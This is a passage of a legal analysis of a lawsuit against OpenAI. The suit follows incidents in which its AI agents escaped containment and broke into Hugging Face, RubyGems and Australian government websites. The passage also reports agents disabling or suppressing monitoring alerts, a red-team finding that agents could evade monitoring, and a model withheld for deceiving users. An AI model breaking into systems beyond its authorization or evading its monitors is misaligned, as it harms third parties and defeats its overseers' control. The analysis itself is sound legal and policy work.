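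OpenAI would answer that the legislature chose to forbid only knowing access. If a judge used the CDAFA's general purpose to condemn careless access, the word "knowingly" would lose much of its effect. LASST can reply that, under *Cel-Tech*, the legislature can decline to make something a crime without permitting it. Both arguments have merit, but a judge who had just rejected the anti-hacking claim for lack of knowledge might well be reluctant to let LASST win on the same statute's purpose.

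California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, is a second possible source of policy. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

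Two of the dangers SB 53 describes are close to what happened in July: a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face hack was far below those thresholds. SB 53 shows that California wants developers to control their internal models, but it is probably too focused on disasters to support the claim by itself.

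LASST would have a more direct argument if it found that OpenAI had broken its own published plan. That could violate SB 53, and LASST might then try to use the violation as the basis for a claim under the unlawful prong. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention such a claim.

### The test from federal trade law

The Section 5 test is more demanding than the balancing test because LASST must meet all three conditions. A judge could find the injury substantial because of Hugging Face's costs and the exposure of its users' private data. The benefits would be assessed in much the same way as under the balancing test. It is harder to decide whether the victims could have avoided the injury.

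In *Davis v. Ford Motor Credit* (2009), a car buyer challenged his lender's late fees and lost under this test, partly because he could have paid on time. OpenAI might similarly argue that Hugging Face could have fixed its software or acted on its early alert. The cyber defense letter supports this argument, since it lists unpatched software and weak logins among the reasons organizations are exposed.

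LASST's best answer is that people who stored private datasets on Hugging Face could not inspect its servers and had no reason to expect an attack from OpenAI's test environment.

A federal case also supports the view that careless security can be unfair even when someone else does the hacking. The Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times and stole guests' payment details. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court let the case proceed even though criminals had carried out the thefts, because a company can be responsible for harm it should have foreseen. LASST could compare Wyndham's repeated breaches with the escapes OpenAI had already seen. OpenAI could respond that Wyndham was the company that got hacked, which makes it more like Hugging Face than OpenAI.

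### Should a court leave this to lawmakers?

OpenAI might also ask the judge not to decide the question. The doctrine of judicial abstention allows California courts to decline to grant relief under the UCL when a case would have them take over a regulator's work or settle complex economic policy, or when an order would be burdensome to supervise and a better remedy exists.

In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a nursing home resident asked a court to enforce the state's minimum staffing levels. An appeals court left the matter to the health department, which licensed and inspected the homes. OpenAI could argue that judging the safety of AI test environments requires at least as much expertise as judging nursing home staffing.

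But California has no comparable regulator for AI tests. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53 but does not license tests or inspect the computers that companies run them on. In *Klein v. Chevron* (2012), a case about gasoline expanding in warm weather, an appeals court said that courts should generally abstain only if there is another way to resolve the plaintiff's complaint.

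OpenAI's better argument is that an order setting standards for its tests could give LASST something close to a rule the governor has already rejected. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms and to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and lets only the attorney general seek its penalties.

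*Capito* strengthens that argument. The court refused to add a duty to warn patients because state and federal rules on hospital prices already struck a careful balance. Axelrad reads the decision as a step toward limiting the unfair prong by making existing regulation relevant. The patient lost even though the California Attorney General had argued that such rules do not displace the UCL unless a law provides for it.

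But hospital pricing is much more heavily regulated than AI testing. SB 53 contains no detailed rules on keeping agents inside a test environment, so a judge who ruled on that point would not be overriding a tradeoff lawmakers had made. The veto of SB 1047 is weak evidence of what the UCL already forbids, and the UCL's remedies are available in addition to those under other laws unless another law expressly provides otherwise.

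The California Supreme Court has also let judges decide difficult economic questions. In *De La Torre v. CashCall* (2018), borrowers challenged the interest rates on consumer loans of at least $2,500, for which the legislature had set no maximum. The court held that a rate could still be unconscionable, meaning unreasonably harsh and one-sided. OpenAI could argue that *De La Torre* is different because a statute specifically applied that standard to consumer loans, whereas LASST relies on the much broader word "unfair".

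LASST would do best to ask for a narrow decision. A judge may well hesitate to say how AI companies should test dangerous models, but could more easily decide whether OpenAI acted unfairly by resuming these tests two days after taking a compromised tool offline.

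## Other intrusions and the risk of a repeat

To get an injunction, LASST has to show both that OpenAI acted unlawfully or unfairly in July and that it is likely to do so again, because courts use injunctions to prevent future misconduct, not to punish past misconduct. According to Constantin, LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court steps in, and it cites other break-ins that came to light after July as evidence.

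### What has to be likely to recur

The rule comes from cases such as *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005). Perot Systems had worked on the computer systems for California's newly deregulated electricity market, and the plaintiff accused it of helping power companies exploit the market's weaknesses during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal on a demurrer, explaining that a judge should refuse an injunction under the UCL if, at the time of judgment, there is no reasonable probability that the past acts will happen again.

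The timing favors OpenAI because a judgment could be a year or more away, and the judge would consider OpenAI's testing at that point rather than in July 2026. *Madrid* also shows that a plaintiff can lose on this point before any evidence comes in. LASST will probably avoid that result because its list of other break-ins gives a judge a concrete reason to think the problem may continue.

A company cannot always avoid an injunction by promising to stop. In *Robinson v. U-Haul* (2016), U-Haul said it had already abandoned a contract term that kept former dealers from working with rivals, but an appeals court still upheld a UCL injunction against enforcing it.

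It is less obvious what LASST has to show will recur. The unlawful prong requires more than another break-in, because the CDAFA forbids only knowing access. In July, OpenAI's staff could deny knowledge by saying they had not expected agents to attack outside organizations. The earlier incidents would make that denial much weaker if OpenAI ran similar agents under the same conditions today. Under the unfair prong, LASST would need to show only that OpenAI is likely to keep testing agents without adequate containment or monitoring.

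### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) reconstructs the May attack from the packages the attackers left behind.

Agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems on May 11 and 12. RubyGems stopped accepting new users on May 12 and reopened registration on May 16. By then it had removed more than 500 malicious packages.

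The agents seem to have been doing research, not a hacking test. Many of their packages collected public documents from UK local government websites. The agents fetched these documents by running their own code on RubyDoc.info, which automatically builds documentation for Ruby packages. They also tried to use a then-unknown flaw to steal RubyGems users' API keys, which let software act on a user's behalf. Nobody has established whether they succeeded.

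RubyGems noticed the attack immediately but did not know who was behind it. Security companies named it the GemStuffer campaign and wondered why anyone would go to such trouble for public information. The three researchers published their answer on September 11, four months after the attack.

They had no access to OpenAI's records, so their case is circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names and 15 listed it as their author, but anyone could have typed those letters. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post about the report, was more persuaded by the similarity to another incident. In that incident, agents doing similar research had used abandoned public wikis, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own.

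OpenAI was investigating the RubyGems report in mid-September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The researchers are probably right about the source of the attack, but an admission from OpenAI or the company's own logs would give LASST stronger evidence.

Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison saw two possible explanations: OpenAI could not find the attack in its logs even after the Hugging Face hack, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. A third possibility is that OpenAI had found it and was still investigating, which is how the company later explained a similar delay in Australia. Any of the three would help LASST to some extent, because a judge asked to trust OpenAI's assurances will want to know that it finds break-ins and reports them promptly.

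The agents also returned, uploading five more packages on May 26 and 27 and another 83 on June 18. OpenAI apparently had not noticed the problem, and RubyGems' temporary halt to registrations had not solved it at its source.

### The Australian government websites

Around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

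OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, other personal information or login credentials.

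The hack of an Australian government website was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI's agents also accessed sites belonging to the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says the unauthorized access in Australia happened in June.

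After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI reviewed its past training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare break-in. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10, four weeks later. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email.

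Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 23 and called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). His government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

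OpenAI apologized on September 28, the day before LASST sued. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. It said it had delayed telling the government because it wanted to give a full account first. It also promised money for Australian cyber defenses and a local response taskforce. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to an Australian parliamentary committee on October 6. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, he explained that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

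The apology is useful to LASST because OpenAI concedes in it that the access was unauthorized. OpenAI does not concede that anyone at the company knew about the access at the time, and the August discovery suggests that nobody did.

The Australian break-ins may matter more to an injunction than their modest damage suggests. OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face hack as the result of an unusual test, in which it told agents to hack and gave many of them impossible tasks. It cannot explain the Australian break-ins that way, because it had asked the agent to look up medical spending. The RubyGems incident also suggests that the problem extends beyond that test. If ordinary research tasks can lead agents to break into computers, making the hacking tests safer would not be enough to prevent another intrusion.

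### What the incident counts measure

Later reports put the number of incidents at between 80 and tens of thousands. These figures count different things, and LASST would damage its credibility if it treated every incident as a hack.

The smaller number comes from California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a public statement quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is the most useful figure for LASST because it concerns OpenAI alone and reportedly came from the company.

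But an agent can be out of control without breaking into someone else's computer, as when agents took over Artifactory, OpenAI's own system, in June. Nobody has published a list of the 80 incidents, so it is unclear how many affected outsiders, how serious they were or when they happened. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knows about. He says the company has handed over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

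Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Lotz describes these more cautiously as possible examples of problematic behavior by agents. The cases are under review at more than one company, so they can't be added to the 80 or all attributed to OpenAI.

The incidents also seem to vary widely. In the second UCL suit that Whitmer and Harrow filed in November, the plaintiffs, led by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, refer to thousands of cyberattacks and similar losses of control under investigation. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The false tip is alarming, but it is not a computer intrusion.

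Even OpenAI's count of break-ins depends on the company's own judgment of what qualifies. It decided that the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not need to be disclosed because it "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age describes the agent trying to reach data that was not public. The attempt failed, so OpenAI may have been right to treat it as minor, but failed attempts are still evidence of what agents are likely to do next. Smalley and Greig mention another failed attempt, against the website of the US Department of Education.

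LASST only has to show that another intrusion is reasonably probable. OpenAI could point out that its review covered billions of runs, which would make eighty losses of control an extremely low rate. That would be a good answer about how often a typical agent misbehaves, but a company that runs agents on this scale can have frequent incidents even at a very low rate.

### What OpenAI has changed

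OpenAI's stronger answer is the steps it has taken since July. The most important one for outsiders is probably a new limit on internet access. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI said it now blocks live internet access in the research environments involved and gives agents saved copies of web pages instead. Agents cannot use these copies to send commands to the servers the pages came from. A working block would have stopped the Medicare break-in.

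The July agents, however, were not supposed to have open internet access either, and they got it through Artifactory. The new system also needs a component that collects pages from the internet, and that component could become the next target. OpenAI may well have designed the system with this risk in mind, but a judge would want evidence that someone had tried to break it.

OpenAI has therefore also expanded its monitoring, and it says its current monitors would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff for urgent review. In October 2026, the company announced in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes the monitoring gap in the July evaluations.

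The threshold in the October commitment may not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, because Sol is older and presumably less capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may monitor weaker models under other rules, but LASST should ask whether it does, because the attack showed that such models can already do serious damage.

Other changes affect what OpenAI does after an alert. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company now reports data security incidents immediately and has an "immediate intervention" system for agents found to be capable of unauthorized actions. OpenAI also has its new framework for spotting misbehaving agents. Prompt reporting would help victims limit the damage, but it would not stop an agent from getting into their systems.

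On the same day as the apology, OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it tended to deceive users. The decision supports the company's claim that it takes these risks seriously. It does much less to prevent another hack like the one on Hugging Face, because the break-ins came from models that OpenAI was training or testing internally, and OpenAI can still run a model on its own computers without releasing it.

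### How well the monitoring works

METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research had deep access to the company's systems and spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. METR published the results in October as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). METR concluded that an agent could have avoided monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

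The second finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's August statement that monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs before the July incident. The two organizations may be describing different monitoring systems. LASST would want to resolve the discrepancy because OpenAI is asking the public to rely on its descriptions of its own safeguards.

METR's conclusions apply to the system as OpenAI used it on July 21. They are good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate around the time of the hack, but weaker evidence about the present, because OpenAI has since extended monitoring to the runs METR found it had missed. OpenAI can also say that it let outsiders look for flaws and then fixed at least one, as a company serious about repairing the problem would.

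According to Bonta's lawsuit, as Boone reported, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This weakness is more worrying because an agent that can switch off its monitor defeats a safeguard that OpenAI now relies on heavily. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This suggests that OpenAI will have to keep improving its monitoring, because each stronger model may find new ways around it.

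OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these findings, and a court should be careful not to discourage such disclosures. But the findings give a judge less reason to be reassured by OpenAI's announcement that it now monitors its strongest models.

### Is this a continuing practice?

OpenAI's best argument is that the agents exploited one period of poor containment, which it has since ended. The RubyGems attack, the Medicare break-in and the Hugging Face hack all took place between May and July, before the company made most of its changes. It began those changes before LASST sued, so it can deny that it acted only to avoid a court order.

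No intrusion after July is known, but this is limited reassurance because these incidents have taken weeks or months to come to light. OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and it took four months for the public to learn who had probably attacked RubyGems. An intrusion in October could still be undiscovered. OpenAI's better monitoring should shorten the delay, so each month without a known intrusion will be better evidence than the last, provided that someone outside the company can check it.

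OpenAI replied to Bonta that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. That is a fair complaint about who gets sued, but if no lab has solved the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to persuade a judge that it has.

The evidence so far supports LASST's prediction that OpenAI's agents will break into someone else's computers again. The company is still building more capable models, it has found that such models are harder to supervise, and its agents have broken into outside systems while doing quite different kinds of work. LASST only has to show a reasonable probability of another intrusion, and it probably could if the case went to trial on the facts known today.

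OpenAI may still have stopped the practice LASST complains about. In July it ran tests without chain-of-thought monitors on a network that agents had recently escaped. OpenAI says it has since cut off live internet access in the research environments behind the Australian incidents and now monitors every evaluation of its strongest models. If that is true, another break-in would more likely result from a flaw in the new safeguards than from a decision to do without them. A judge could then reasonably view the problem as a past failure that OpenAI is still repairing, particularly on the unlawful prong, where LASST must show that OpenAI is likely to act knowingly.

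To win this argument, OpenAI would have to prove that the repairs are real. It can present its later safety improvements to show that an injunction is unnecessary, even though LASST could not use them to prove fault. Once it does, LASST can ask for test results, alert records and any unpublished findings from METR, and can question the staff who run the monitors.

The dates of the 80 incidents would probably help most in judging the risk of a repeat. If nearly all of them came before OpenAI changed its safeguards, its claim to have fixed the failure would be convincing. If they continued at a similar rate into the autumn, LASST would have good evidence that the changes had not worked.

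## What the injunction would forbid and whether a court could grant it

Even a judge who expects another break-in can grant an injunction only in terms that OpenAI can follow and a court can enforce. According to Lotz, LASST has asked for three orders:

- An access order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization. Bot Mutiny quotes a fuller version, which includes access through AI agents that the defendants "develop, deploy, modify, or use".
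- A general order would forbid "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices".
- A public-harm order would forbid "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public".

The only money LASST wants is attorneys' fees.

The access order matters most because it deals with what happened to Hugging Face. It closely follows subdivision (c)(7) of the CDAFA but adds AI agents.

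### The court's power

The power to grant these orders comes from *Section 17203* (2023) of the California Business and Professions Code. The section lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition by anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in it. The judge does not have to use this power, even if LASST proves a violation.

Courts traditionally refuse to enforce criminal law by injunction, partly because a criminal defendant is entitled to a jury and a higher standard of proof. This could have been a serious obstacle for LASST, since the CDAFA is part of the Penal Code, but section 17202 of California's Business and Professions Code makes an exception for unfair competition cases.

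Private plaintiffs have won UCL injunctions. The film studio Fox won a UCL claim against Netflix without a trial and obtained an injunction that barred Netflix from soliciting employees under contract with Fox. An appeals court upheld the injunction. Fox was protecting its own contracts, though, while LASST wants to protect other people's computers.

### Permanent and preliminary injunctions

A court grants a permanent injunction as part of its final judgment, after the plaintiff has proved its case. The injunction can last indefinitely, although a judge may change or end it if the facts or the law change. A preliminary injunction, like the one Amazon won against Perplexity, is temporary. Before granting one, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

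LASST sued more than nine weeks ago but does not seem to have asked for a preliminary injunction. That would take a separate motion, and no coverage of the suit mentions one. By comparison, California's attorney general and three city attorneys moved for a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft about seven weeks after suing them in 2020, according to the trial court's *Order on People's Motion*.

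The plaintiff in the separate Jane Doe case against OpenAI moved faster. *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked the same court for an immediate temporary order, to be followed by a preliminary injunction. She wanted OpenAI to cut off one ChatGPT user and make sure he had not opened new accounts. A judge could fairly easily check whether OpenAI had obeyed.

LASST has good reasons to wait before seeking a preliminary injunction, although OpenAI could say the delay undermines LASST's warning about another break-in. An early motion would force LASST to argue about standing and knowledge before seeing any of OpenAI's internal records. A private plaintiff that wins a preliminary injunction must also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If the order delayed OpenAI's tests, the bond could be far more than a small nonprofit could afford. Public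 prosecutors do not have to post one, which makes it easier for a state attorney general to ask for early relief, as Florida's did the day before LASST sued.

### The rule against orders to obey the law

Under California law, an injunction must be "sufficiently definite to provide a standard of conduct" for the defendant and must let the court tell whether the defendant has violated it. A judge therefore should not simply order a defendant to obey the law.

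The US Supreme Court gave another reason for this rule in *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941). A newspaper publisher had refused to bargain with a union, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered it not to interfere with its employees' legal rights in any way. The Court narrowed the order because the publisher would otherwise have risked contempt for future violations unrelated to the original one.

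A more recent California example is *Long Beach Memorial Medical etc. v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2021). Hospitals had given emergency care to 3,609 members of the insurer Kaiser without a contract that set the price. They billed about $31 million and Kaiser paid about $16.5 million. State law required Kaiser to pay the "reasonable and customary value" of the care, and the hospitals wanted an injunction against future underpayment. The trial judge thought such an order unworkable. The appeals court also rejected it because it would be too vague to enforce, according to a summary by the law firm Severson. The order would have required Kaiser to pay a reasonable amount, as the law already did, without specifying that amount.

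Judges apply this rule even when nobody objects. In a *Tentative Ruling*, Los Angeles judge Tamzarian (2025) was ready to grant a default judgment against a cannabis company that had failed to defend its case. But he called the plaintiff's proposed ban on "further violations" of California's civil rights law impermissibly vague.

Two cases about gig workers show how much an injunction's wording matters. San Diego's city attorney sued the grocery delivery company Instacart for treating its shoppers as independent contractors. The trial judge rejected the city's first draft and found the second "little better", so he wrote a short injunction himself. It forbade Instacart from "failing to comply with California employment law" in its treatment of shoppers in San Diego. In *The People of the State of California v. Maplebear, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal reversed that order as too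 vague, particularly because voters had since changed the law on such workers.

By contrast, an appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from classifying their drivers as independent contractors (Justia's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc*). Both companies could tell what that order required.

### How LASST's three orders compare

The general order will almost certainly fail. It would cover OpenAI's advertising, wages and contracts as well as its agents, which makes it even broader than the order against Instacart.

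The public-harm order is not much clearer. The meaning of "unfair" in consumer cases is unsettled, and LASST does not specify how serious a threatened harm would have to be. It is also unclear whether, to violate the order, OpenAI would have to know only what it was doing or also that a court would consider it unfair. So OpenAI could not use the order to decide whether a particular test was allowed.

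The access order has a reasonable chance of being granted because it concerns one kind of conduct, the kind LASST is suing over. OpenAI could still object that "without authorization" is unclear. The phrase clearly covers an agent that logs in with a stranger's password, but it is less clear whether it covers one that copies public web pages against a site's terms of use. OpenAI could also object that the order applies to any agent it develops, which could include agents that customers run for their own purposes.

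A judge could fix both problems by limiting the order to agents that OpenAI itself runs in training and testing. The order could forbid those agents from using other people's credentials or getting past technical barriers without the owner's permission. LASST would still get nearly all of what it wants, since all the break-ins it complains about came from OpenAI's internal work.

### What the access order would add

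OpenAI could argue that the order is pointless because the CDAFA already forbids the same thing. The main difference would be that if OpenAI violated the order, LASST could ask the court to hold the company in contempt without filing a new lawsuit.

The fines for violating the injunction would be small. For each act of contempt, California law allows a fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for the individuals responsible. The court can also make the violator pay the other side's legal fees for the contempt proceeding. Under section 17207 of the Business and Professions Code, someone who intentionally violates a UCL injunction can owe up to $6,000 per violation, but only public prosecutors can collect that penalty. Even if a court treated each of the 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran code as a separate violation, the penalty would be at most $246,000.

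Court supervision would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money. A judge could require the company to report on its compliance and tighten the order after a violation. The order would also impose a duty on OpenAI by name, and its lawyers would have to explain that duty to the people running the tests. An engineer who wanted to resume testing two days after an escape might then face harder questions than OpenAI's staff seem to have faced in July.

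### If an agent broke into another server

Suppose the access order is in force while OpenAI runs a hacking test. An agent finds an unknown flaw, gets onto the internet and uses a stolen password to enter a university's server.

To prove contempt, LASST would have to show that the order was valid and clear, that OpenAI knew about it and could comply, and that OpenAI willfully disobeyed it. Because a contempt finding would punish OpenAI, LASST would have to prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in the lawsuit itself. LASST could easily prove that OpenAI knew about the order, but the parties would dispute what OpenAI's staff knew about the university.

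If nobody at OpenAI notices the access until Monday, OpenAI is probably not in contempt, because it did not knowingly cause the access. This could be true even if OpenAI had skipped every sensible precaution.

The result could be different if an engineer got an alert at midnight, saw the agent inside the university's server, and left it running until morning to find out what it would do. LASST could then argue that OpenAI knowingly caused the access from midnight onward. If the alert showed only that the agent had reached the internet, LASST would have to rely on willful blindness, which would be even harder to prove in a contempt case.

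The access order would therefore push OpenAI to stop an intrusion it knew about, but would do much less to make it prevent one. Based on the public evidence, OpenAI probably would not have been in contempt if the order had been in force in July 2026.

The word "knowingly" could also give OpenAI a reason to monitor its agents less, because every alert could become evidence of what the company knew. The doctrine of willful blindness would only partly solve this, as it does not cover a company that merely neglects monitoring.

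LASST has a reason to use the word, since an order against accidental access would prohibit more than the CDAFA does. But if LASST won under the unfair prong, the judge could leave the word out.

### An order to take precautions

LASST could have asked the court to require specific precautions. For example, OpenAI might have to check before each hacking test that agents could not reach the internet, keep chain-of-thought monitors running throughout the test, and stop testing after an escape until it understood how the agents got out.

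This kind of order would make the university case much simpler. LASST would need to show only that OpenAI had willfully skipped a required check, regardless of what its staff knew about the server. The order would also protect OpenAI from being held in contempt if it had done every required check and an agent escaped anyway.

LASST has not publicly explained why it did not ask for this. Likely reasons include that a judge may feel unqualified to design a test environment and that the CDAFA contains no rules about how to build one. A trial court raised a similar concern when San Diego's city attorney sued Kaiser over inaccurate lists of doctors. Horvitz & Levy's *People v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc* (2026) reports that the court found the legislature had chosen not to impose accuracy requirements.

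Required checks could also become outdated before the case ended, because future models may escape in ways that today's checks would miss. OpenAI might then do no more than the order required.

If LASST won an order requiring new precautions, OpenAI could also put it on hold for a year or more by appealing. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a defendant to act, but not one that only forbids something. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021).

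LASST might avoid some of these problems by asking for a conditional ban. In *People ex rel. Brown v. iMergent* (2009), an appeals court upheld an order that barred a company from selling its products without first making the disclosures a particular statute required. A similar order could bar OpenAI from running hacking tests on any network that agents had escaped from until an outside expert had checked the repair. OpenAI would argue that this was a command to take action, and a court would look at the order's practical effect. But the order would address the July 7 restart, the best-documented failure in the case, without making the judge write a full set of safety rules.

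LASST can still ask for something like this. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint also requests "[a]ny other relief deemed just and proper". If OpenAI contests the case, the judge can grant relief that the complaint does not describe, as long as it fits the claims LASST has proved.

### Would an injunction interfere with security testing?

Security testers often break into computers, but they normally have permission. A bank might hire a company to attack its network, or a software maker might invite the public to look for flaws under published rules. The access order would allow this work because the owner has authorized it. OpenAI could also keep attacking its own test machines.

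Some cases would be difficult. If a customer asked an OpenAI agent to test one server and the agent moved to another, the order might apply once OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI might respond by stopping such jobs more quickly, which would inconvenience customers but is a reasonable precaution when an agent has entered a server it wasn't asked to test. Independent security researchers would be less affected, because the injunction would bind only OpenAI and people acting together with it.

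The public-harm order would be more likely to discourage useful tests. OpenAI's lawyers might block an evaluation because they could not tell whether a judge would call it unfair, and the company would then release the model knowing less about what it could do.

### Attorneys' fees

Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, and the UCL does not change that. To recover its legal fees from OpenAI, LASST would have to rely on section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, an exception for public interest cases. The case must have enforced an important right and brought a significant benefit to the general public or a large group of people. The court also considers whether private enforcement was necessary and whether its cost makes an award appropriate.

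A meaningful injunction would probably satisfy the public benefit requirement, since it would protect people with no connection to LASST. OpenAI could argue that LASST's suit was unnecessary because Attorney General Bonta was seeking an order over the same hack. LASST sued seven weeks before he did, but it would still need to show that its work added something to his.

LASST's decision to represent itself alongside Gerstein Harrow should not prevent it from recovering fees. The California Supreme Court has refused fees to lawyers who represent themselves, but in *PLCM Group v. Drexler* (2000) it let a company recover fees for work by its in-house lawyers. That case concerned a contract, so OpenAI could argue that it does not apply here. Gerstein Harrow's fees would not raise this problem.

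LASST might recover fees even without winning a judgment. Under California's catalyst theory, a plaintiff can count as successful if its lawsuit caused the defendant to provide the main thing the plaintiff wanted. The California Supreme Court kept this theory in *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), three years after the US Supreme Court rejected it for federal fee laws. DaimlerChrysler had advertised that a pickup truck could tow 6,400 pounds, when it could safely tow only 2,000. After buyers sued, the company offered to take the trucks back.

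The court required the lawsuit to have enough merit to make the defendant fear losing, rather than just the cost of fighting. The plaintiff must also have made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing, and coverage of LASST's case does not mention one.

LASST would struggle to show that its suit caused OpenAI to change. OpenAI had tightened security before September 29 and was already under pressure from the Australian government and the press. LASST could point to OpenAI's October announcement that it monitors every evaluation of its strongest models, but the timing alone would not prove the lawsuit was the reason. Internal messages linking the change to the suit would be much better evidence, as would a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to new limits on its tests.

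## Government actions over the same conduct

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on November 16. His suit is easier to win than LASST's because he does not have to show that he lost money, and his main claims do not require proof that anyone at the company knew about the break-in. It appears to be the first suit by a US state over the hack, according to a BBC report summarized by Bot Mutiny. Other states have sent a letter, issued a subpoena and filed lawsuits, but the lawsuits mostly concern harm from ChatGPT.

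### What California alleges

Bonta is suing the same two OpenAI entities as LASST, plus 100 "Doe" defendants, placeholders that let him add people or companies later. Rijo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* that the 31-page complaint accuses OpenAI of violating the UCL and creating a public nuisance, which is roughly an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the public.

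California Attorney General Bonta calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. He quotes a 2017 internal message about becoming a for-profit company as evidence of motive, but it is weak evidence about tests that OpenAI ran nine years later.

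Part of Bonta's UCL claim is about deception, which LASST has not alleged. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

At least one detail in the complaint is open to dispute. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company learned this from its own alert on July 19. The difference would not help OpenAI much, since the attack was already over by then.

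### What Bonta adds to the evidence

Bonta sued seven weeks after LASST and could use facts that had come out since. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. Some of those agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The complaint also describes agents gaining administrator access to the system where OpenAI stores its own passwords and keys.

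The employee records could also help LASST. Much of what the agents took from Hugging Face was code and test files, and a judge may take the exposure of personal details more seriously.

Rijo also points out that OpenAI admits losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents but has publicly reported only 27 of them. The gap supports Bonta's complaint about secrecy. To prove deception, he would also need to show that leaving out the other incidents made something OpenAI told the public misleading.

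The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but does not know firsthand. The state's allegations, like LASST's, are not findings.

### The public nuisance claim

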